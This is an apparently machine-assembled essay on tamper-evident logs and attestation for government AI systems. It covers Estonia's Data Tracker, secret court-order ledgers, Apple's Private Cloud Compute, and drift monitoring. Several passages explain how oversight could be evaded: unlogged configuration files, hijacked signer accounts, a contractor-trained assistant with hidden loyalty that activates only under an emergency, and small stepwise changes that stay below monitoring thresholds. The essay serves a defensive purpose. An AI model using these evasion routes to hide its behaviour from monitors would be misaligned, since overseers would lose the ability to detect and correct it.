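The Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who reviews whether the state respects the constitution, made a larger scandal public. Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, had checked about 2,000 bank statements without legal authority, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. It obtained them through the enforcement register, a system that bailiffs also use. Pakosta suspended the unit's access in summer 2025 after an inspection, as Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) reported. The account holders apparently could not see these queries in the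 tracker at the time.

The ministry then made the tracker a condition of using the enforcement register. Agencies had to connect their systems by 1 October 2026. The tax authority and the bailiffs met the deadline, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not, and on 22 October the ministry asked for their access to be closed, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). This resembles Chrome's refusal to accept unlogged certificates, except that a minister has to enforce it, and a minister who was helping to seize power could restore the police's access.

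### A duty to report, with exceptions

On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill to make the Data Tracker compulsory and sent it to parliament. More than 300 databases would have to connect, the last by the end of 2030, according to Tähismaa (2026) in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* ("The Data Tracker becomes compulsory for all state agencies"). Residents would be able to see each entry for three years.

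The bill requires the agency that requests the data to send the entry to the tracker. The reasoning is that this agency knows best why it needed the data and whether the query must stay secret for a while. But it also has the strongest motive to leave out an improper query. If the database kept its own list of the queries it answered, an auditor could catch such omissions by comparing that list with the tracker.

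Agencies may delay showing an entry during a criminal investigation, which makes sense when the subject might destroy evidence. But a government that wanted to watch opposition politicians could keep the entries hidden by opening an investigation and never closing it. The Information System Authority would review whether exemptions are justified, but it is a state agency. An independent court or the Chancellor of Justice would be a better check on long delays.

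Even a complete list of queries might not give a resident all the information she needs. The University of Tartu research proposal *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems* suggests that the tracker may not show which details an agency saw, whether a person or a program requested them, or why. It also says that a search for someone's prescriptions may leave no entry if it finds none. Tähismaa describes the tracker as showing who looked, when and for what purpose, so it may have improved, or what it shows may differ between databases.

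Residents also have to remember to check for new entries. In *State Registry Data Access Notifications for Estonian eID Holders*, Statsenko (2025) set out to build a phone app that alerts people to them. Alerts could help residents detect improper queries much sooner, but they wouldn't help much with changes to an AI system. If someone removed the signature check from the justice ministry's assistant, a detainee would see only that the ministry had opened her file, which it would have done anyway.

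### Why Britain closed its registers

Britain tried something closer to a certificate log with GOV.UK Registers, which the Government Digital Service launched in 2016. It published official lists, such as the names of countries, and offered inclusion and consistency proofs like those of Certificate Transparency. Parliament's petitions website took its menu of countries from one of these lists, according to *Using registers to build a service*.

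The service closed in mid-March 2021. The Government Digital Service's *New guidance for publishing data* (2021) explained that the service had never left its first trial stage and that individual organisations would host their own data instead. UKAuthority's *GDS terminates two data services* noted that it held "just 51 datasets" after five years. None of these reasons involved a failure of the cryptography. Few people had reason to suspect secret changes to a list of countries, so there was probably little demand for the proofs.

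Government Digital Service's *Historical GOV.UK Registers* points to archived copies, so the old lists remain available. But the announcement came less than four weeks before the planned closure, and the body that ran the service could end it on its own. A ministry could abandon a log of AI changes just as easily unless the law required it to keep the log and its AI systems could not be changed without it.

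## A public ledger for secret court orders

Many of the government AI systems that would matter most to a usurper are classified, and record-keeping rules often exempt them. A public log of changes to these systems would have to be useful to outsiders without revealing what changed. Estonia's hash calendar keeps the contents secret, but it gives outsiders no list of entries to check. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar problem with the secret orders that US judges issue to let investigators obtain people's data from technology companies. In the paper's design, judges, investigators and companies all post entries to a public ledger, and anyone can check that the entries are consistent with one another without being able to read them.

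### Orders that stay sealed

The problem was raised by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston from 2004 to 2018 who ruled on many such requests. Judges usually seal these orders from the public so that suspects don't flee or destroy evidence, and they often forbid the company to tell its customer. The secrecy should end with the investigation, but in The Markup's *Fighting Government Secrecy About Surveillance* (2021), Smith said that 99% of the time, a case that started out sealed in his courthouse stayed sealed forever.

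Smith (2009) reported in *Kudzu in the Courthouse* that over 5,000 orders and warrants issued since 1995 were still under seal in one federal court in southern Texas. According to the 2008 ruling *In Re Sealing & Non-Disclosure of Pen/Trap/2703(D) Orders*, clerks recorded each such order by hand in a large cloth-bound volume called the Green Book and put the sealed papers in manila envelopes.

Nobody knew how many sealed orders courts issued nationwide. Smith (2012), in *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered*, started from an official count of 15,177 completely sealed magistrate cases filed in 2006. That count left out cases with any publicly visible detail, so he examined the dockets of three districts and found that sealed orders equaled 40% to 47% of their magistrate cases. Even the lowest percentage implied more than 42,000 sealed orders nationwide in one year. He estimated that there were over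 30,000 electronic surveillance orders alone, more than the secret foreign intelligence surveillance (FISA) court had issued in its whole history.

Other sources don't supply the missing data. When the Wall Street Journal asked 25 large federal courts about their surveillance orders, most could not provide even basic data, according to IRE's *Sealed court files obscure rise in electronic surveillance*. Google counted 3,655 warrants from California agencies between 2018 and 2020 for data on every phone in a given area, but The Markup found that the agencies had reported only 41.

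The secrecy also prevents appeals. The person under surveillance doesn't know about the order, and the company saves money by complying. When a judge refuses a request, the agency may prefer not to appeal, because a higher court could set a precedent against it.

Smith proposed a public cover sheet for every order, giving the kind of data, the suspected crime, the reason for the seal, and how long it would last. Frankle and colleagues wanted to give courts more choice about how much to reveal.

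### One order, three entries

The design depends on commitments, which are published values that each fix a secret document without revealing it. If the judge published a plain hash of an order, a suspect could hash likely wordings of an order against himself and look for a match. In the prototype, the judge therefore adds a random 256-bit string to the document before hashing it, so nobody can test guesses without the string.

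Suppose the FBI wants a suspect's emails:

1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires. She keeps the order and the random string, and gives both to the FBI.
2. The FBI posts a commitment to its request and a proof that the request matches the order. It then sends the request to the email company.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request with the FBI's entry. It hands over the emails and posts a commitment to its reply, with a proof that it sent only what the order covered.
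4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open her commitment. She publishes the order and the random string, and the public hashes them together. If she has altered a word of the order, the result won't match her original entry.

Frankle and colleagues assume that judges are honest but forgetful, and that agencies and companies may lie. In 2016 a Brooklyn prosecutor was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this design, the ledger would have contained no judge's entries matching the forged orders.

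The ledger can't force a judge to open an order. She might refuse, or lose the random string needed to verify the document. But the expiry date is public, so people would know that the order was overdue. *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network that can unmask users in some cases, relies less on one person. A group of organisations runs its ledger and releases the unmasking requests, with their reasons, after a fixed delay.

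Frankle and colleagues leave open who would run the court ledger. They suggest all the participants together, the appeals courts, or a single body such as the Supreme Court. A single operator could show different versions of the ledger to different people, so it would need outside witnesses.

### Proving a match without showing it

The proofs in steps 2 and 3 are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who proves she is an adult without revealing her name or birthday.

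In the court ledger, the FBI needs to prove that it asked for the same email account the judge approved. Roughly, it claims to know an address and two random strings such that hashing the address with the first string gives the judge's commitment, and hashing the same address with the second gives the FBI's own. The software turns this claim into a long series of simple arithmetic steps and produces a short proof that every step is correct. Anyone can check the proof against the two public commitments. If the addresses differ, the FBI cannot in practice produce a valid proof.

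Such a proof still reveals which judge's entry the request matches, and therefore roughly when she approved it. The FBI can instead prove that its request matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders without revealing which one. This protects the investigation better, but the public can no longer see whether the FBI used one order for ten requests.

The keys for making and checking proofs may be a weak point. Generating them requires random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the keys together. The keys are then safe if at least one institution behaves honestly and destroys its share of the random numbers. For a ledger meant to expose usurpers, at least one of those institutions should be outside the leadership's control.

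*SAMPL* (2019), a later design by Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, criticises these proofs on the grounds that knowing what an order says is different from obeying it. This criticism is a little harsh, because asking for the right account is part of obeying the order. But the prototype by Frankle and colleagues only checked whether two committed texts were the same. If an order covered one month of emails and the FBI asked for ten years, a proof about the address alone would still be valid. Frankle's team says that proofs could make other comparisons, such as whether one number is less than another, but they did not build those.

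### Counting orders without pooling files

Courts could also publish statistics without showing each other their files. The method is called secure multiparty computation. Each judge splits her number into random-looking pieces that add up to it, and sends each piece to a different court. The design uses the twelve regional federal appeals courts, but three are enough to show how it works:

| | Orders issued | Sent to court 1 | Sent to court 2 | Sent to court 3 |
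|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7 | 52 | −81 | 36 |
| Judge B | 12 | −20 | 45 | −13 |
| Judge C | 3 | 14 | 9 | −20 |
| Total | 22 | 46 | −27 | 3 |

Each court sees only its own column and announces its total. The three totals, 46, −27 and 3, add up to 22, the number of orders the judges issued. No court learns how many came from Judge A unless all three combine their columns. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so that even someone holding eleven of twelve pieces learns nothing about the original number.

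The courts can also count how many judges issued more than a certain number of orders, such as ten to Google. This could reveal a problem Smith described to The Markup: investigators could choose which judge to ask, and judges who tended to approve warrants got a much larger share of the requests.

The calculation can't correct a false number that a judge enters. But if every order has a commitment on the ledger, the total number of orders should equal the number of commitments.

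### How fast the prototype ran

Frankle and colleagues wanted to be able to compute the statistics with about 1,000 participants, roughly the number of federal judges. When all the judges shared the computation equally, adding up numbers from 300 of them took nearly eight minutes. When the twelve appeals courts did the computation instead, the prototype added up numbers from 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds, not counting the time to send in the pieces. Lower courts could also go offline once they had sent their pieces.

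Counting judges above a limit was much slower, because the courts have to compare hidden numbers. The larger tests took tens of minutes, which would be acceptable for a report published once or twice a year. The twelve-court version handled almost 250 judges in about the time the equal version needed for 35.

The zero-knowledge proofs were small and quick to check:

| | Measured result |
|---|---|
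| Size of a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments |
| Time to make a proof | a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Time to check a match with one named order | a few milliseconds |
| Time to check a match with one of 1,000 orders | about a third of a second |
| Storage for the keys that make proofs | about 1 gigabyte |

Google and Microsoft together received 37,757 requests from US law enforcement in 2016. One proof per request would have taken up about 11 megabytes in total.

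These tests show that computing power would not be the main obstacle. However, they ran on a single 16-core computer with invented data. The statistics tests simulated each judge as a separate program, so they don't show how the system would cope with slow connections, lost passwords or judges who forget to take part.

### When both sides stay silent

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force a log to match real events. Their design relies partly on the participants watching each other. If the FBI posts one request but sends the company another, the company can see the difference and tell the judge. If the company doesn't post its reply, the FBI can report that. Each has a reason to report the other, because staying quiet could make it look negligent or complicit.

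If the agency and the company cooperate, they can post nothing or post a false but consistent story. The proposal relies on the courts to catch this. When prosecutors use the data as evidence, the judge should check that the proper entries are on the ledger. This gives investigators a good reason to log their requests if they want a conviction, but much less reason if they only want information, for example about an opposition politician's contacts. The paper notes that much of what agencies collect under the FISA court may never leave the agencies.

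Companies have cooperated in this way before. Panwar and colleagues cite a report by the Justice Department's inspector general, which found that company employees had given the FBI telephone records after only a spoken request or an email. The employees believed the requests concerned major counterterrorism investigations. Panwar and colleagues also doubt that companies would report an agency, because the companies might fear retaliation.

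In *SAMPL*, every request and reply goes through an independent enforcer, such as an inspector general, who checks that it stays within the court order without being able to read the emails. This would catch an agency that asks for more than the order allows, and companies would no longer have to accuse the government. But the design assumes that the enforcer is honest and that the agency and the company don't bypass the enforcer by dealing with each other directly. Many inspectors general also answer to the executive they oversee, which makes them a weak safeguard against the current leadership.

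### When the rules are secret too

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a ledger for cases where the government keeps even the rules secret. With it, an agency can prove that a secret record complies with a secret rule without disclosing either. The agency also can't backdate its records, so it couldn't invent a rule in December and claim to have followed it since June.

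According to a passage quoted by Bamberger and colleagues, such proofs let outsiders confirm that decisions followed a rule fixed in advance rather than an official's whim. They can't show that the rule was lawful. If a secret rule allowed the defence minister to approve any change to an AI system during an emergency, every change the minister approved would comply with it. To check whether the rule was lawful, someone outside the executive would have to read it.

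### What courts did instead

No court appears to have adopted the ledger. In August 2018, MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported that the team was exploring a prototype of its system, called AUDIT, with individual federal judges. Smith hoped court administrators would embrace it, but he left the bench that year. MIT's project page, *AUDIT* (2018), lists the paper but no court that uses the system.

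The federal court in Washington, D.C., took a more conventional approach. In 2013 the journalist Jason Leopold asked it to unseal surveillance records from closed criminal investigations. His petition initially sought almost twenty years of sealed applications and related orders, according to Howell's *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold*. The court first refused, partly because of the work involved, but an appeals court ruled that the workload was not a good enough reason. The lower court then issued a standing order setting out how the public could access such records, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal court issues win for public access*. The government can black out details such as names and phone numbers.

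Getting that far took nine years and a lawsuit. A public list of orders with expiry dates would have helped Leopold from the start and required no advanced cryptography. The commitments would have added evidence that the documents the court released were the originals. For forgotten orders, the simple list would probably provide most of the benefit.

### A classified model update

Frankle and colleagues suggest that their design could also work for the FISA court, clinical trials and secret public spending. To apply the design to AI, suppose a defence ministry uses a classified model to summarise intelligence reports, and wants to replace the model's weights and add an instruction to its prompt.

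A judge or inspector outside the ministry would fill the role of the judge who signs surveillance orders. She would approve a document containing the hash of the new weights, the full text of the instruction and the reason for the change. She would then post a commitment to this document, along with the date it should become public.

The contractor would post a commitment to the hashes of what it delivered, with a proof that they match an approved change. The ministry's administrator would do the same for what she installed. The proofs would have to use hashes because the weights are far too large. The prototype handled texts of up to 1,232 bytes, and a hash is 32 bytes.

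Someone must also keep the approved document and its random string safe until the opening date. If only the ministry had them, it could destroy them, and nobody could open the commitment. The approver could encrypt a copy and divide the key among two judges, two legislators from rival parties and the national audit office, so that any three of the five could decrypt it together. A single careless or dishonest keyholder could then neither leak the document nor destroy it.

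The commitments may have to keep their contents secret for decades. For the most sensitive material, Frankle and colleagues recommend a type whose contents no amount of computing power can reveal, although their prototype used ordinary hashes. However, this type relies on a mathematical assumption to stop its maker from opening it to show a different text. If someone broke that assumption, a ministry could replace the instruction it had used with a harmless one. A national security agency may care more about secrecy, but courts and legislators should care at least as much about preventing substitution.

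Different readers could get access to the document at different times. A legislative committee with security clearance might read the instruction on the day of the change, while the public might wait five years. Prosecutors and historians could still use it then, but a usurper would already have been in power for five years. Unless someone with clearance reads the entries early or someone leaks the instruction, a problem in its wording will go undetected for at least as long as the period of secrecy.

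The public would immediately see how many changes the ministry had logged and when. If it normally logged four a month and then logged thirty in the week before an election, legislators would have reason to ask why. Foreign intelligence services would see the same burst and might learn that an operation was coming. The ministry could hide such bursts by posting the same number of entries every day, some of them empty, but this would hide them from the public too.

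### Nobody on the other side

The court design works best when the participants want different things. An email company wants to keep its customers and has lawyers who can challenge an order. If the case goes to trial, a defence lawyer can ask whether the evidence was obtained legally.

A classified model update may have none of these checks. The contractor works for the ministry and wants to keep its contract. If the ministry's own administrator edits the prompt, no outside company is involved. Nobody is on trial, and the people affected may never learn that an AI system helped decide what happened to them. So if an administrator makes an unapproved change and posts nothing to the ledger, there may be no one who both knows about it and has a motive to report it.

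The approver would also hear only the ministry's side. Describing judges who approved surveillance without appeals or public scrutiny, Smith told The Markup, "We were the law." A judge in that position might approve a new instruction because it looked harmless and nobody was there to explain how it could be misused.

A government could partly make up for this by appointing an opponent with security clearance, such as an inspector chosen by the opposition parties. She could argue against changes before approval, appeal to a higher court and make unannounced visits to hash the model and prompt in use. But she would need to know that the machine the ministry showed her was the one it actually used.

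## Apple's private AI cloud, where unlogged software receives no data

Private Cloud Compute is a group of servers that run Apple's AI models when a task is too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple announced it in June 2024 and released it that October. A device checks which software a server is running and sends data only if that software appears in a public log. If an engineer installed an unlogged program on a server, devices would not send data to it. Browsers treat unlogged certificates in much the same way. xAI, by contrast, could run a prompt that did not match its public record.

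The check relies on attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software is running on it. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, the statement typically includes a hash of the running code, the processor model and the firmware version. The machine that is about to receive the data has to provide this statement first, whereas an inspector who visits a ministry can be shown the wrong machine.

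### From the phone to the answer

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long note, a task that Apple sends to its servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Apple devices and found that it does use the published protocol, with some deviations. The request goes through these steps:

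1. Before a server enters service, Apple takes detailed images of its components, seals it and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys. The keys sit in a separate part of the chip, the Secure Enclave, which prevents anyone from copying them.
2. The phone collects tokens that prove it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is.
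3. The phone asks for available servers through a relay that another company runs, so Apple does not see the phone's internet address.
4. The servers send back their attestations. Each contains hashes of the server's software and is tied to a public key.
5. The phone checks the certificates and compares the hashes with the releases in the public log.
6. The phone encrypts the note, then encrypts the key to the note so that only the servers that passed can open it.
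7. One of those servers decrypts the note, returns a summary and deletes the data.

An administrator can't bypass step 5 by starting a logged version and altering it afterwards. The servers have no remote login or debugging tools, and the hardware blocks any code that Apple has not signed and approved for that server. Apple also can't remove a release from the log without being detected.

Outsiders may have to wait to inspect a release, however, because Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates come out, if that is sooner. Until then, a monitor may have only a hash. A ministry could do a lot of damage in 90 days, so a government log would need to make the readable version available, at least to a court, before the change takes effect.

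### What the hashes cover

The log protects some parts of the system better than others:

| Part of the system | How Apple treats it |
|---|---|
| Operating system and programs | Hashed, attested and listed in the public log |
| Model weights | Same protection against alteration as the code, but Apple's promise to publish hashes mentions only code |
| Settings | Some can change while the server is running |
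| Instructions sent with a request | Come from the user's device, so the server's hashes don't cover them |

The entry on settings comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. It captured the table of contents of Apple's 2026 security guide, which lists a chapter on settings and downloaded files that "manage node behavior" between restarts. Apple may limit these settings tightly, but in a tax office the inspection threshold would be this kind of setting.

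Other designs cover the weights explicitly. Tinfoil (2025), a company that runs AI models in protected hardware, says its software checks both the code and the loaded weights against a public log. If this works as described, the check would detect a contractor swapping the weights of a ministry's assistant.

The justice ministry would also have to put its system prompt inside the hashed software and make the server reject standing instructions from anywhere else. Otherwise someone could delete the signature check from the prompt and every attestation would still be valid.

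### A published program that works differently from its source code

AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, based on a talk by the security entrepreneur Jonathan Mortensen, points out that someone still has to inspect a published program before it can be trusted. Apple makes inspection harder than it could be because it publishes the finished programs but only part of the source code, and outsiders can't rebuild the programs from source to confirm that the two match.

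Apple's published source code includes a signature check for one of the phone's access tokens, but the live service accepted tokens that Dittmar and colleagues sent with the signature blanked out. It also accepted supposedly single-use tokens two to five times, and it did not enforce a link between two kinds of token that, according to Apple's documentation, it verifies.

These faults concern who may use the service. The study did not find that a phone would send data to unlogged software. But a reviewer who read only the source code would have believed the signature check was on. If a ministry published source code in which its assistant flags unsigned detention orders, a court would want to rebuild the program and compare its hash with the one in the log.

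### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google has a similar service called Private AI Compute. Google says the service protects data on both ordinary processors and Google's own AI chips (TPUs), so that only the user can see it. Google's *Private AI Compute technical brief* links to instructions for a public ledger. Google hired a security firm to review the system from spring 2025. The review included 21 person-days on the overall architecture and 20 on the code that handles encryption and attestation, according to NCC Group (2025).

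Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, before rolling it out. Mortensen called Meta's approach essentially identical to Apple's, although the hardware differs. His company sells a comparable service, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to servers that Google owns. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent hardware makers. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google and Apple wrote open-source software for the underlying machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple said in June that it would phase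 in the full protections over the summer.

This arrangement is more instructive for a government log than the original because Google owns the machines but can't decide which software Apple's customers will accept.

### When an unlogged change causes an outage

An ordinary log can't show that an entry is missing, but in Apple's design a missing entry interrupts the service, because users' devices won't send data to unlogged software. If the justice ministry used this design and an administrator installed an unlogged version of the assistant, officials' computers would stop sending it detention orders. The officials would notice within minutes, but they might mistake the interruption for a technical fault, and their managers would be under pressure to switch off the log check until someone fixed the problem.

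The design can't stop a logged program from reading instructions in an unlogged file, and the attestation would stay valid no matter how often someone rewrote that file. Grok's public prompt record has a similar gap.

A harmful change can also be logged properly. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, built a system that lets an organisation run only logged software. Before each new version starts, the system checks four things:

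- The signature matches the software.
- The signer is on the organisation's list of authorised people.
- The public log contains the entry.
- The entry was made while the signer's short-lived certificate was valid.

Someone who takes over an authorised person's account can pass all four. The fake release then appears in the log under the account holder's name, usually about 12 minutes later, and a monitor has to notice it.

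Fotiou and colleagues therefore suggest an optional waiting period, or time lock, during which a logged change can't take effect. If the ministry waits 24 hours and a monitor checks the log every six hours, someone has at least 18 hours to block a bad release. Urgent security fixes would have to wait too. A ministry could exempt them, but it would need someone else to decide what counts as urgent, because otherwise a plotter could label any change a security fix.

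### Who refuses when the state owns both ends

Apple's log works because millions of devices outside its data centres won't send data to servers running unlogged software. Apple also writes the software on those devices, so it could remove the check in an update, but independent researchers can take the updated devices apart, as Dittmar and colleagues did, and might find the change. The same check would offer less protection on officials' laptops, because the ministry owns them and its IT department can change them all in an afternoon.

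| System | What performs the check | Who could change the check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's cloud | Users' devices | Apple, through a software update |
| Cohere's private AI service | A gateway on the customer's network | The customer |
| Fotiou and colleagues' system | The site where the software runs | Whoever sets the site's policy |
| A ministry's own assistant | Officials' laptops | The ministry |

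The AI company Cohere places the gateway with the customer. The gateway sends a fresh challenge to the AI service and compares the reply with an approved policy. This protects a bank or a ministry from its supplier, but it does not protect the public from the ministry, because the ministry approves the policy.

Controls on tools have the same limitation. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks an AI model's requests to use outside tools unless they are recent, signed and allowed by policy, and logs the requests it accepts. In tests, the system rejected more than 98.7% of faulty requests. But Jamshidi and colleagues exclude insiders and stolen signing keys from the threats they consider, and a minister or a ministry's own administrator is an insider.

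So the refusal has to come from someone who controls something the ministry needs. For example, a court could require every AI review of a detention order to be signed with a key that the hardware releases only to logged software. The court's own computers would reject any review without that signature. As long as officials obeyed the court, the ministry could still run an altered assistant but couldn't use the results to keep anyone in detention.

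An independent database owner could likewise refuse queries from an unlogged AI system. Estonia's enforcement register works somewhat like this, but a minister decides who has access.

Neither arrangement would constrain an intelligence unit that analyses its own intercepted messages on its own servers, because it needs no data or approval that outsiders could withhold. A ministry could also keep the logged system running for show and do its real work with a different model.

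### Servers in the ministry's own building

Researchers have shown that hardware attestation can be defeated. Hardware makers respond by repairing flaws and by limiting what they promise. The chipmaker AMD fixed the applicable problems and released new firmware after a joint security review with Google, according to Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration*. Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, notes that commercial makers explicitly exclude attackers with physical access to the machine from the threats they promise to protect against.

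This exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre and mostly fears remote intruders, but it is a serious gap when the suspect owns the building. Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is, so a court would need its own people to inspect the site and control who enters. The court might do better to keep the servers with a body that the ministry doesn't command.

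Apple plans for attackers with physical access. Its system keeps them from steering a chosen person's requests to a machine they have compromised, so they would have to attack on a large scale and risk discovery. That helps an iPhone user who is one among millions, but it would help much less at a ministry with four servers that all handle detention orders.

Somebody must also vouch for the hardware. In Apple's own data centres, Apple designs the chips, certifies the servers and runs the service, so users have to trust it not to certify a fake server. People would have to place the same trust in a government that made its own AI chips. Buying from two foreign makers and requiring attestations from both would be safer, though the government might regard depending on them as a security risk.

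### Logging a model without knowing what it will do

A hash identifies a set of weights but doesn't show how they behave. If a contractor trained the ministry's legal AI assistant to be loyal to the minister before delivering it, the ministry would log the hash, the servers would correctly attest to it, and the court's computers would accept the results. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) describes the same limit for software in general. Attestation confirms that the intended program is running, but not that the program is free of backdoors.

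Outside audits can also leave this gap open. The *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* found that Apple's controls over server setup were effective for the year to April 2026, but the auditor expressly gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.

A log is more informative if it also records how the weights were produced. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes a method that records which training examples a model used, when it used them and which version resulted. The method combines these records in a Merkle tree and stores the root on a blockchain, so the developer can't later edit the list without detection. If the contractor had trained the assistant on memos in which emergency powers are always found lawful, a court could read those memos, though it could not read the weights.

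The system also estimates how much each training example influenced an answer. At several points during training, it calculates which way the example pushes the model's weights and which way a test question and its recorded answer would push them. If the two directions agree, the example made the model more likely to give that answer. A court could ask which memos contributed most to a finding that a decree was legal.

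Chen and colleagues tested this on a type of neural network used for images and a medical model that combines several kinds of data, and found that both still predicted well. The influence calculation needs more compute as the number of weights grows, so it would need a lot for a large language model. Listing the training documents needs much less and may be more useful. But the list covers only the training that the system observes, so a contractor could start from a model that already had the loyalty and log every later step honestly.

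### Models that keep learning

Some AI systems update their weights while in use. If the assistant learned from officials' corrections all day, its weights could have a new hash every few minutes. A check like Apple's would either keep stopping the service or approve thousands of versions that nobody had examined.

In *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, Nagaraj (2026) proposes logging changes in a model's behaviour instead. The company and an outside examiner agree on a fixed set of questions and record how the approved model answers them. After each update, they measure how much the answers have shifted and add a log entry once the accumulated shift passes a limit. Each model state also gets a chained hash that covers the new weights and the training data.

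The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible answer it compares the old probability p with the new probability q, and adds up the results:

```
D = sum of p × ln(p / q)
```

Suppose the assistant flags an unsigned detention order with probability 0.98 before an update and 0.90 after it. Then D = 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10), which is about 0.051. If the limit is 0.05, the change would trigger a log entry.

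Suppose the same decline happens in eight updates of one percentage point each. The eight values of D add up to only about 0.008, less than a sixth of the limit, although the assistant ends up just as unreliable. Nagaraj acknowledges that the running total does not measure the distance from the approved model. An examiner should therefore also compare each new version directly with the approved model, which would again give 0.051 after the eighth update.

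More sensitive measurements help, but Nagaraj proves that at any fixed level of sensitivity, some changes to the weights are too small to detect. He does not calculate how large these changes can be. He concludes that this kind of monitoring can reduce the need for periodic inspections of the model itself but can't replace them.

A simpler solution for government systems is to forbid learning during use. The contractor trains a copy, tests it, logs it and replaces the old version with it on a fixed date. Anthropic already supplies Claude to the US Defense Department in roughly this way. The ministry's assistant would adapt more slowly, but each version would stay the same long enough for someone to examine it.

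### Testing the model from outside

People without access to the weights can still repeat questions and compare the answers, as the Lisbon researchers did with Grok. Dittmar and colleagues did this while running standard knowledge tests on Apple's model from December 2025 to early March 2026. Apple announced a new model in January, but selected requests gave the same results when repeated, so the researchers concluded that Apple had not changed the model answering their requests.

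How much such a test can detect depends on its size. Suppose the ministry's assistant normally misses 2% of unsigned orders. Every night an inspector gives it 100 unsigned orders and raises an alarm if it misses six or more. If the misses are independent of each other, the chances of an alarm are:

| True share missed | Chance of an alarm on one night |
|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 1.5% |
| 3% | 8% |
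| 10% | 94% |

The inspector would almost certainly catch the large change within two nights, but would usually need more than a week to notice the small one. She would also get five or six false alarms a year. More test orders would improve all of these figures.

Outsiders may not be able to run enough tests. Apple offers no general interface for querying its cloud model, so Dittmar and colleagues had to build their own on Macs with security protections switched off. Apple's systems allowed about 1,000 requests a day per access credential, and sometimes suspended a credential for a month or two after as few as 400 consecutive requests. Such limits protect the service from abuse but would hinder inspectors, so the law would have to guarantee them access.

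Repeated tests are best at finding changes that affect everyday answers. A model that handles detention orders correctly until the government declares an emergency would pass the nightly tests, because none of the test orders mention an emergency. The inspector could add mock emergency decrees and orders naming opposition leaders, which might expose a crude loyalty, but she would still have to guess the circumstances in which the model was trained to behave differently.

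## What present rules record, and proposals to record more

US and EU rules already require records of many changes to government computer systems. Usually the body that makes the change keeps the record, and the public can't read it. None of the rules below requires an outside witness to countersign the record.

### Federal security controls

Most US federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It applies to computer systems in general, including those that run AI. An agency rates the harm each system's failure could cause as low, moderate or high, and a higher rating requires more controls.

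From the moderate level up, a control called CM-3 requires the agency to review proposed changes, approve or reject them, document the decision and keep the record. If the justice ministry were a US agency, an administrator who wanted to delete the instruction about unsigned detention orders might need approval first. But the agency decides which types of change the control covers and how long to keep the records. If it includes new software but not edits to a system prompt, she could delete the instruction without approval and still comply with CM-3.

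Other controls require each audit log entry to show what happened, when and where, how it turned out, and who or what was involved. The agency must protect the entries from alteration and deletion. At the high level, it must also protect them with cryptography and copy them to a physically separate system, but both copies remain under the head of the agency.

NIST also describes one control that requires two people to authorise a change and another that requires two people to authorise deleting audit records. Neither is in the standard set of controls for any level, so agencies can leave them out.

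In 2021 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-31, which required agencies to keep most security logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage. Agencies also had to give logs to the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, on request. The executive order behind the memorandum also called for periodic checks of the logs against stored hashes. The FBI and CISA can therefore read the logs from outside the agency, but both answer to the same president as the agency does.

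OMB's 2025 memorandum on AI, M-25-21, requires agencies to monitor "high-impact" systems after deployment, including for changes to the system. Agencies must also publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The public might learn from that list that an agency has an assistant for reviewing detention orders, but not that someone rewrote the assistant's prompt. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

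### A contract clause for suppliers

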